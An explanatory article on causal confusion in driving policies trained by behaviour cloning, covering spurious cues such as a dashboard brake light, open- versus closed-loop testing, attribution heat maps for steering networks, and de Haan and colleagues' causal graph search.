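# Causal confusion in driving policies learned by imitation, and whether explanations can expose it

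## Behaviour cloning and the misleading cue

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying an expert. In driving, a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions at each moment while the expert drives. The expert may be a person or, in a simulator, a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Engineers then train a neural network to output the expert's action when given the same readings. Researchers call the resulting function from readings to actions a policy.

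*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces behaviour cloning to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, long before deep learning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driving networks, finds that imitation of human or expert driving is still the main source of supervision, although many systems now add other training signals.

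Causal confusion is one way a cloned policy can fail. Some cue in the recordings accompanies the expert's action without causing it, and the network learns to depend on that cue. Once the network drives for itself, the cue no longer reliably accompanies the right action. The link between cue and action in the data is a spurious correlation, and a spurious correlation that a trained policy relies on is a shortcut. De Haan and colleagues also call the failure causal misidentification.

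### What training minimises

Suppose a recording holds many moments, or frames. In frame i the policy's input, its observation, is oᵢ, and the expert's action is aᵢ. The policy π has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training searches for

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

which is the setting of the parameters that makes the summed penalty smallest. The penalty ℓ measures how far the policy's output lies from the expert's action in a single frame, for instance as the squared or the absolute difference between two steering angles. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, use this objective with one addition, a route command such as "take the next right", because the same view of a junction can call for different actions depending on where the car is going. Networks have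 grown a great deal since the early systems, but the supervised formulation is the same, as *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) points out.

The behaviour cloning loss depends on the expert's actions but not on the expert's reasons for them. If two features of the observation predict braking equally well, a policy gets the same loss whichever one it uses. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot tell spurious correlations from true causes using demonstrations alone. To do so, it needs either an explicit causal model or demonstrations gathered in the situations that the policy itself brings about.

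A policy can learn a misleading cue only if its inputs contain that cue. The policy of Codevilla and colleagues takes one camera image, the car's own speed and the route command, and outputs control actions. Guan and colleagues list a wider range of inputs for current systems, including several cameras, laser scanners, radar, maps, goal points and text. Most of these systems output a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller then follows. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, takes images from several cameras and a history of the car's own motion, and outputs a written chain of reasoning followed by 64 future positions spaced a tenth of a second apart. In Alpamayo 1, a model of the same family, the motion history consists of 16 poses covering the last 1.6 seconds, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).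 The model card of a later model in the family, *Alpamayo2 Super*, also lists motion history among the inputs.

A modern driving policy's inputs include information about its own recent behaviour, such as the car's speed. Codevilla and colleagues argue that the policy needs the speed because a network given only a single image cannot learn whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. But what the car did a moment ago is also a very good predictor of what the expert does next.

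### Recorded driving and the policy's own driving

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a network receives in use will be similar to those in its training data. Driving breaks this assumption because each action changes the car's next observation. The training data contain situations that resulted from the expert's driving, but once the policy is driving, the situations result from its own actions. This difference is called distribution shift.

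*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how a cloned policy's mistakes can accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes, in expectation, over a drive of T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows 10 mistakes per drive, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors did not affect later inputs. The bound is higher because a first mistake may put the car somewhere the expert never was, where the policy has had no training and errs more. Many cloned policies do far better than this worst case, but some problems reach it.

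The same split leads to two ways of testing a policy. Open-loop evaluation runs the policy on recorded driving and compares its outputs with the expert's actions; the outputs have no effect on the next frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it encounters next.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but researchers have disputed for years how well they predict driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and compared their steering error on recordings with the share of trips they completed. Among the half that predicted steering best, the absolute correlation was only 0.39 when the recordings came from one forward camera. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings also included cameras pointing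 30 degrees to either side, whose images resemble the view from a car that has strayed off course. Two networks had similar prediction error, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer routes and more measures and found an even weaker link. One reason they give is that almost all recorded driving is uneventful, so an average over frames hides the few moments that matter.

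Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results on two benchmarks. For seven methods, distance from the recorded path had no significant relation to the closed-loop score. For eight methods, a score that checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. Eight methods is a small sample, and some were still ranked in the wrong order, but the result suggests that open-loop testing has some value.

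Models can still do far worse when driving than when planning from recorded frames. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns when they planned from recorded frames. When the same models drove in simulation, they passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. This is not evidence of a shortcut, since Gao and colleagues trace many of the failures to small heading errors inside the junction. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered made a model fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

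*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls a low loss on held-out recordings "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability". The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but it seems doubtful that it is necessary, since Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that a network with relatively high prediction error may drive well.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two imaginary networks of identical design. Model A receives an image that shows both the road ahead and the dashboard, while Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but on the road B drives well and A does not, even though A has more information. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on. Its output therefore depends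 on an effect of braking as though it were the cause.

The paper presents this as a thought experiment ("To illustrate, consider") and gives no measurements for it, so evidence that real networks behave this way has to come from other cases.

A hypothetical example shows how the fault stays hidden. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten separate braking episodes of ten frames each. In the paper the light comes on immediately, but suppose here that it shows the expert's action from the previous frame. A policy that just copies the light misses the first frame of every episode, when the expert is already braking but the light is still off. It gets the next nine frames right, then brakes for one frame after the expert has stopped braking. That makes two errors per episode and 20 in all, so the policy matches the expert in 98% of frames.

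When the policy starts driving, the light is off, so the policy does not brake and the light stays off. Its rule does not connect pedestrians with the brake, so it fails to brake when a pedestrian steps out in all ten episodes.

| Policy | Errors in 1,000 recorded frames | Open-loop score | Episodes in which it brakes when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the light | 20 | 98% | 0 of 10 |
| Watches the road, starts to brake three frames late | 30 | 97% | 10 of 10 |
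| Never brakes | 100 | 90% | 0 of 10 |

The policy that copies the light scores better on recordings than one that responds to the road with a short delay, but in the car it behaves exactly like a policy that never brakes. Copying can also leave a policy stuck braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose network receives its own previous action as input. After the car brakes once by mistake, that input is "brake", so the car keeps braking.

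The usual safeguard in machine learning, testing on held-back data, does not help here because the light goes with the brake in those recordings too. Another thousand hours of recordings would contain the same pattern. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues stress that this is not ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. A policy that relies on the light does well on such new examples.

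The 20 errors include the first frame of every episode, so anyone who scored those ten frames separately would find the policy wrong on all of them. But that person would need to suspect the problem already, and the errors exist only because of the assumed lag. If the light comes on within the same frame, as in the original story, the copier scores 100% on the recording, and no subset of the recorded frames will distinguish it from a policy that watches for pedestrians. For the same reason, training does little to favour a network that learns to spot pedestrians as well as the light. Such a network would get at most two more frames right in every hundred with the lag, and no more without it.

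An experiment can show whether the light or the pedestrian causes the expert to brake. The expert ignores the light when someone switches it on by hand, but brakes when a pedestrian is put in the road. De Haan and colleagues base their formal causal model on such interventions.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

The brake-light example combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the light correlates with braking in the recordings, which anyone can check by counting frames, without running a network. The second is that a given policy relies on the light. Checking this requires changing the light while leaving the rest of the image alone, and seeing whether the policy's output changes. The third is that this reliance does harm, which depends on the situations the car gets into and is tested most directly by driving.

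A correlation in the training data doesn't mean that a policy relies on it, and relying on it isn't always a mistake. A network may receive the dashboard image and still learn to brake for pedestrians. A policy may also use its own speed to decide how hard to brake, as a good driver does. Even a policy that copies the dashboard's brake light does no harm on an empty road. A car can also fail without having learned a shortcut, as the heading errors in turns reported by Gao and colleagues suggest. A collision in a simulator therefore doesn't prove causal confusion, and a strong correlation in the training data is only a reason to look for it.

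The obvious repair is to mask the dashboard. This works for a light that isn't needed for driving, but masking is much less attractive for speed or past motion, which can both help and mislead the policy.

### Before the road

Before a driving policy enters public traffic, developers usually test it first with log replay, an open-loop test on recorded drives, and then in closed-loop simulation. Often they also test it on a closed track, where a dummy can stand in for a pedestrian. Alpamayo-R1, for example, reports open-loop tests, closed-loop simulation and drives in a real car. Guan and colleagues point out that log replay cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, and that simulation cannot establish that the results carry over to real roads.

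A policy that brakes only when the car's brake light is already on would pass log replay but fail in simulation at the first pedestrian, where its failure to brake would be obvious. A shortcut that misleads the policy only at one kind of junction, or only after a long stop, is caught only if the tests include that situation. When the simulated car does hit someone, we cannot tell from the crash alone whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, reacted too late, or was following the brake light.

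Explanation methods are meant to reveal a policy's reliance on a misleading cue, if possible before a crash. An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heat map that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. If a policy copies the dashboard light, one would hope to see a bright spot on the dashboard. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a specific property, such as a red traffic light, from the network's internal activations.

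## Heat maps of what steering networks look at, 2016 to 2018

NVIDIA trained PilotNet, a steering network, by behaviour cloning. It received a single image from a front-facing camera and output one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero on a straight road. It had no information about the car's speed or its previous steering, so any shortcut it learned had to be visible in the image. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) set out to find which parts of the image the steering depended on. They wanted to improve the network and to "create trust that the system is paying attention to the essential cues".

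The first of the network's nine layers put the pixel values on a standard scale. Five convolutional layers then ran small filters across the image, and each filter produced a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Three fully connected layers turned the last feature maps into the steering number. The training data came from human drivers, but NVIDIA added altered images that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with the steering that would return the car to the middle of the lane. By 2020, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), PilotNet output lane boundaries and a path for a separate controller to follow.

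### VisualBackProp

The group had already published its method for drawing the maps. Deep convolutional layers should contain little that is irrelevant to the steering, but their feature maps are coarse. Early layers have fine detail and a lot of clutter. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combine the two as follows:

1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
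2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it.
3. Multiply these two maps point by point.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next map down, and continue until the result is as large as the input image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

A spot is bright only if the network was active there at every layer. The method is fast because it reuses numbers the network has already computed. It took 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score back through the network. NVIDIA could therefore show the results live on a monitor in the test car.

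The score that a pixel X receives is

score(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_(e in P) aₑ

where c is a constant, γ(X) is the pixel's value, each P is a path from the pixel up through the convolutional layers, and the aₑ are the activations along that path. The network's weights are missing from this formula. They do appear in the paper's own definition of a pixel's contribution, which has aₑwₑ/(aₑ + bₑ) in place of aₑ, with wₑ a weight and bₑ a bias. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when the filters are small.

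There is a bigger gap at the other end of the network, because the calculation starts from the last convolutional layer and leaves out the fully connected layers that produce the steering. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) makes this objection and questions whether the method finds the regions that contribute to the output. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered left where the other steered right. In practice, the convolutional layers were trained for steering, so strong activity in them probably matters to the steering, but this assumption needs to be tested.

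The 2016 experiments used recordings released by Udacity, an online education company, with 190,000 images for training and 20,000 for testing. As training went on, the bright areas gathered on the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left-hand marking disappeared and the bright area moved to the right-hand one. Lines running across the road stayed dark. But in one image the map marked other cars instead of the lane markings, and in a sharp turn, where the steering was wrong by more than 20 degrees, it marked what the paper calls a low-quality cue. The maps helped to diagnose that failure, but only after a comparison with the human driver's steering had revealed it.

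PilotNet's heat maps marked lane lines and the bases of cars. On a road without painted lines, they marked the parked cars along the edge, and elsewhere the grass verge. They also marked a half-hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the PilotNet group knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind. Another group applied VisualBackProp to its own steering network in *Deep Steering* (2017) and counted the silhouette of a valley among the "key evidences".

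### Moving the marked pixels

To check whether the marked regions controlled the steering, Bojarski and colleagues selected every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold and added a 30-pixel margin around these regions. They slid the enlarged regions sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place, then repeated the test moving only the background, and again moving the whole image. In each case, they recorded the median change in steering over 200 images at each distance.

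Sliding the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance they moved, and by nearly as much as sliding the whole image. Sliding the background had a much smaller effect. The paper plots these results as three curves but describes the gaps between them only in words.

Because it is an intervention, this test gives better evidence than the maps alone, but it is less precise than it looks. The group chose the 30-pixel margin by trial, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image the enlarged regions cover, so some of the effect may come from the road surface around the marked objects. They also moved everything marked at once, so if the map marks a lane line, a car and a hedge, the test can't separate their effects. The test checks whether the map marks what the network steers by, not whether the network should steer by it, so a network that steered by the hedge alone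 would pass if the map marked the hedge.

### Kim and Canny's filter

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) built part of the explanation into the network. The convolutional layers, adapted from NVIDIA's design, reduce each image to a grid of 10 by 20 regions, each described by 64 numbers. An attention layer gives every region a weight, and the 200 weights add up to one. The network multiplies each region's numbers by its weight before computing the steering, so a region with a weight near zero can hardly affect the output. A recurrent layer, which carries information from frame to frame, helps set the weights.

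They tested this on about 16 hours of driving in California, or more than 1.2 million frames. The errors below are average differences between the network's steering angle and the human's on test recordings. Each range covers three settings of a penalty that makes the network spread its attention more widely.

| Recordings | Frames | Hours | Error without attention | Error with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
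| Comma.ai: highway and city, day and night | 522,434 | 7 | 2.54° | 2.44–2.56° |
| Hyundai research centre: highway, day | 80,180 | 1 | 1.27° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity: city, day | 650,690 | 8 | 4.12° | 4.15–4.19° |

Attention cost almost nothing in accuracy, at least in open-loop evaluation, the only kind that Kim and Canny report.

A high attention weight doesn't mean a region affects the network's output. The attention layer has to pass on anything that might be useful, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, and later layers determine how it is used. Kim and Canny therefore added a filter. They enlarge the attention map to the size of the image, scatter 500 points over it, more densely where attention is high, and group nearby points into blobs. Then they black out the pixels inside one blob at a time and run the network again. The final map keeps only the blobs that change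 the output when blacked out.

The filter discarded 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on the Hyundai recordings. The paper does not report the percentage for Udacity. On two of the three datasets, then, more than half of the attended regions had no effect that the filter could detect, which is a strong reason not to read a raw attention map as an explanation.

Kim and Canny call the discarded blobs "spurious" because the network attends to those regions but doesn't use them. If a network has learned a spurious correlation, such as the one between the dashboard brake light and braking, the light does affect the output, so the filter should keep it on the map as a true influence.

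The filter can also miss real influences. If the network can steer by either of two lane lines, blacking out either one alone changes nothing, and the filter discards both. The paper also describes the filter's criterion in two ways, as an effect on the output and as a decrease in prediction performance. Under the second description, the filter would discard a distracting cue whose removal improves the steering, even though an engineer would want to know about it.

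### Maps based on gradients

Unlike many other attribution methods, VisualBackProp does not use gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes. In the table, F(x) is the output for an image x with pixels x₁ to xₙ, and x′ is a baseline image, usually plain black. Aᵏ, which has Z positions, is the k-th feature map of a chosen convolutional layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

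| Method | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | If this pixel changed slightly, how fast would the output change? |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | If the output kept changing at that rate, how much would the pixel's present value account for? |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | How much of the difference between the outputs for this image and the baseline belongs to this pixel? |
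| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ | Which broad regions contain features that push the output up? |

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the plain gradient to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x alone raised the output. If a network is already braking as hard as it can for a truck, its output may be flat in the same way, and the gradient map would then be dark on the truck.

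Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But the user has to choose a baseline, and any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets a score of exactly zero. With a black baseline, that includes every pixel of a pure black car.

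Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed the method in *Grad-CAM* for image classifiers and captioning systems. It works on feature maps instead of pixels, so its heat maps are coarse, 14 by 14 in two common networks. It applies to any output that has a gradient, including a steering angle, but its ReLU keeps only what increases the output. If a higher number means further left, the map leaves out whatever makes the network steer right, and seeing that requires running the method again on the negated output.

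Kim and Canny's filter belongs to a simpler family of methods, which remove one input and measure the change in the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the basic form as F(x) minus F(x with xᵢ set to zero). This is the most direct test of whether an input affects the output, but the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

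### The right place for the wrong reason

The maps highlighted lanes, road edges and cars, and researchers took this as evidence that the networks had learned what they should. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that PilotNet learns features that "make sense" to a human and ignores structures irrelevant to driving. Kim and Canny concluded that their network uses features that human drivers use.

A heat map that highlights the car ahead doesn't show why the steering network depends on it. The network might use that car to avoid hitting it. But in most recorded driving the car ahead is in the same lane and going the same way, so a network could also keep its error low by following it. The map would highlight the same spot in both cases, and the difference would show only when the other car took an exit. The 2016 image in which the map marked cars and not lane markings is consistent with either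 explanation.

Parked cars, bushes and the valley have the same ambiguity. The 2017 paper treats bushes along the road as a subtle feature that engineers would have struggled to program by hand. They may well be a good cue, since the road tends to run between them, but they are only a correlate of the road's edge, and the cue is wrong where the bushes don't follow the road. The pixel-shift test can't determine how the network uses a bush, because it moved all the marked regions together.

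Image heat maps also leave out inputs that are not in the image. PilotNet had no such inputs, so this did not affect the original maps, but most later driving policies receive the car's speed or recent motion. Suppose a policy's braking is 0.1 times a signal from the car ahead plus 0.9 times its own previous braking. With both at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give the image 0.1 and the previous action 0.9. A heat map of the image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as VisualBackProp's is, would show the car ahead brightly lit and nothing else. The map would suggest that the policy was braking for that car, although nine tenths of the braking came from copying its previous action.

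The mathematics does not force this mistake, since speed can have an attribution score like any other input, and completeness lets one compare its share with the image's. But the choice of baseline is again a problem. If the baseline speed is zero and the car is standing still, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so speed gets no credit, even if the policy keeps the car stopped only because its speed is zero. Gradient times input also gives speed a score of zero in this case.

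The early experiments could not have exposed a car that wrongly stays stopped, because their networks controlled only the steering. The researchers also removed frames recorded at speeds below 5 metres per second from the 2016 data and below 1 metre per second from Kim and Canny's.

It was also hard to know how far to trust the maps. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when an attribution looks wrong, one can't easily tell whether the network or the attribution method is at fault. A map that looks sensible may also misrepresent what the network does. None of these studies trained a network with a known fault to see whether a map would reveal it, though other researchers have since run that test.

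### Attribution on driving networks now

Many current driving models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Attention weights set how much each patch takes from every other. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* that a heat map of these weights is misleading because what a patch passes on is its attention weight times a vector computed from its contents. A patch with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a patch with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.2.

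Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector. They then use gradients to find what matters for a particular action, such as slowing down. They average these gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added, which removes scattered bright pixels. They report that their method ranks pixels by importance better than five other methods. They reject integrated gradients with a black baseline for driving because black cars and dark clothing are common on the road.

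The cleaner maps are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, since a network might depend on small, scattered details. The model in this study also only labels which actions are possible in a single image. It does not drive, and it has no speed input that it could rely on instead of the image.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study full planners, which take images from several cameras and output a path. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and look for the set S that best explains the planned path. A set scores well if the path moves little when the planner sees only S and moves far when S is missing. This extends Kim and Canny's masking test to groups of regions and to a whole path.

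Yang and colleagues then test whether the shape of the map can predict a bad plan. Three statistics measure how concentrated the map is overall, how spread out it is within each camera, and how unevenly it falls across cameras. On three planners, a model using these statistics separated plans that would hit something from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Statistics about the number and layout of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so the map's shape doesn't just reflect how crowded the street is. The correlation with path error was weaker, about 0.30. Flagging the 10% of unseen scenes with the highest scores caught 40–42% of the worst 10% of plans.

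That is a useful change from judging maps by eye, because nobody has to decide whether a bright region looks sensible. The result is still open-loop, and a "collision" means that the planned path overlaps an object in the recording. A high score is a warning about a plan but doesn't identify the cue that caused the problem. The method is also slow, taking 3 to 21 minutes per scene depending on the planner.

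*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) avoids the delay by training a small extra network to predict the attributions. This network scores each planned path on each of six driving rules while the car drives, without changing the path. Its explanation is a learned estimate of what the slower calculation would have given, so it can contain errors that the slower calculation would not.

The carmaker XPeng has since applied integrated gradients to a driving model meant for customers' cars. *TuringPAI* (2026) used them to check whether a version of the seven-camera model that compresses visual information still depends on the same things as the full version. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both versions marked the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. At night they marked the traffic signal and the rear of the leading SUV. The paper calls this a qualitative comparison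 and, more cautiously than the early papers, describes the marked objects as cues "associated with the planned trajectory". But the maps cover only the last of the four frames that the model receives, so they are poorly suited to showing whether it estimates its own speed by comparing frames and relies on that estimate.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, criticize saliency maps more broadly because the maps show what a model focuses on in the input but not what it has learned to represent. They study planners that also take speed, acceleration and a route command as inputs, and attribute the planners' outputs to single internal features instead of pixels.

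## The causal account of 2019 and its critics

Engineers knew the symptom long before it had a name. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre truck around obstacles using images from two cameras. Several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to pick out, but they gave the network only one pair of images at a time. People steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well, and a network can work out that rate by comparing frames. Muller and colleagues expected such a network to keep turning at whatever rate it already had. They wrote that the robot "would simply turn in circles", but they report no test of this prediction.

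Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Each network received the front camera image and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the sketch also showed where the car itself had just been.

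| Overhead sketch | Shows the car's past positions | Perplexity on recordings | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
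| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

Networks given history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on every measure. Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, adding history raised that probability from about 0.37 to 0.43 in the first pair of rows. In an intervention, the game's driver took over after the car had got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds.

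The spreads are wide, but the same reversal appears with both kinds of sketch. When Wang and colleagues added a road map instead of the car's history, perplexity got slightly worse, and interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.99 per 100 metres with the sketch that turns with the car. An added input can evidently hurt driving without offering a tempting cue, so some of the harm from history may have the same unknown cause. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution.

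### A graph of the expert's reasons

De Haan and colleagues took these numbers as strong evidence for a causal explanation. In their model, the observation at time t consists of n quantities, X₁ to Xₙ. Some of them cause the expert's action, A, and they call the rest nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, together written Z, influence all the present quantities. They call Z a confounder because it makes nuisance variables correlate with A, by influencing both them and the quantities that cause A.

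In the model, p(A | X) is how often the expert takes action A in recorded moments that look like X, and p(A | do(X)) is how often the expert would take it if someone set X by hand. Setting X by hand removes every arrow leading into X. In the thousand-frame version of the brake-light example, the expert brakes in 90% of the frames where the light is on. If someone switched the light on in randomly chosen frames, the expert would brake in 10% of them, the same rate as in the whole recording.

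Once the policy drives, Z contains the policy's actions instead of the expert's, so the present quantities X occur in new combinations, but the expert's way of responding to them stays the same. De Haan and colleagues treat any such shift as though someone had set X from outside. They therefore aim for p(A | do(X)), because a policy that matches it for every X will be right however the situations change.

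"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also proves that matching the expert's p(A | do(X)) requires the correct causal graph. Intervening on X removes the arrows into it, so a quantity in X is then independent of A exactly when it has no arrow to A. If the learner's model and the expert's agree on p(A | do(X)) everywhere, they agree on which quantities are independent of A, and hence on which have arrows to A. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that independence always reflects a missing arrow and never a coincidence.

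That assumption fails easily, so recordings alone seldom reveal the graph. A standard test checks whether a variable still carries information about the expert's action A once the previous state and action, Z, are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Two real causes in the input shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with A, and one nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given Z, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have dismissed all three variables, with the nuisance variable scoring highest. The figures fell so far because the simulator computes the present state X exactly from the previous state and action, so X adds almost no information once Z is known.

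### Searching 2ⁿ graphs

Each of the n quantities either is a cause or isn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. Training a separate network for each is out of the question when n is 30. De Haan and colleagues train a single network f for all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

G is a list of n ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so a zero in G blanks out the matching quantity. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a blanked quantity from one whose value happens to be zero. Training repeatedly draws a new G at random, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of the inputs.

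Choosing among these policies takes evidence from outside the recordings. If an expert is available, the search runs as follows:

1. Let the mixture of policies act, and collect the situations it gets into.
2. Pick the situations in which the policies disagree most with their own average.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Score graphs by how well their policies match the answers, and keep the best.

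The alternative, called policy execution, uses a reward instead of an expert. The program draws a graph, runs that graph's policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then makes graphs similar to the successful ones more likely in the next draw.

Both procedures give each quantity one weight and score a graph by adding the weights of the quantities it includes. With 30 quantities, there are over a billion graphs but only 30 weights. But because the weights are added, a quantity that helps only in combination with another may get the wrong weight.

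Images need an extra step, because a single pixel can't usefully be classed as a cause or a nuisance variable. De Haan and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The training encourages each number to represent one feature of the scene. They use 30 numbers for two of their games and 50 for a third.

### Five games with a planted cue

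The experiments cover MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, de Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue themselves, using the expert's previous action. For MountainCar and Hopper, they included that action in the list of inputs, and in the comparison condition they replaced it with random noise. For the Atari games, they printed a symbol for it on the screen.

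All the policies reached a validation error close to zero. Those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others or never reached it. In Pong, they had lower validation loss but scored worse, the same pattern as in the Grand Theft Auto results.

De Haan and colleagues compared their search with three existing methods. Dropout blanks inputs at random during training; Bansal and colleagues had used it to keep a driving network from copying its past actions. DAgger comes from the 2010 paper by Ross and colleagues that also gives the T²ε bound. It repeatedly runs the policy, gets the right actions from the expert for the situations the policy reaches, and retrains the policy with those actions added to the training data. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy in the environment until its behaviour matches the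 expert's demonstrations.

| Method | Extra requirement | MountainCar and Hopper | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search by policy execution | A reward per episode | Near the clean-input policy after tens of episodes | Matches the clean-input policy on Pong and UpNDown, improves Enduro |
| Graph search by expert query | An expert who answers | Closes part of the gap with few queries | Ineffective |
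| Dropout | None | Helps, but less than graph search | Helps only on UpNDown |
| DAgger | An expert who answers | Similar reward after hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper | – |
| GAIL | Practice in the environment | Matches policy execution on Hopper after about 1,500 episodes; not run on MountainCar | No better than chance |

The clean-input policy for Atari in this table also works from the compressed images, which cost some performance on their own.

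On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct graph. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues checked the graph by eye. They randomized the numbers that the search had labelled as nuisance and turned the result back into a picture. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable. With a random graph of the same size, the ball and paddles changed too. This is a convincing explanation of what the chosen policy uses, but a reward guided the search and the experimenters knew what to look for.

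The GAIL result fits poorly with the causal account, because GAIL has no causal graph, yet its learning curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly. De Haan and colleagues conclude that causal confusion is not a problem for GAIL and object only to the number of episodes it needs.

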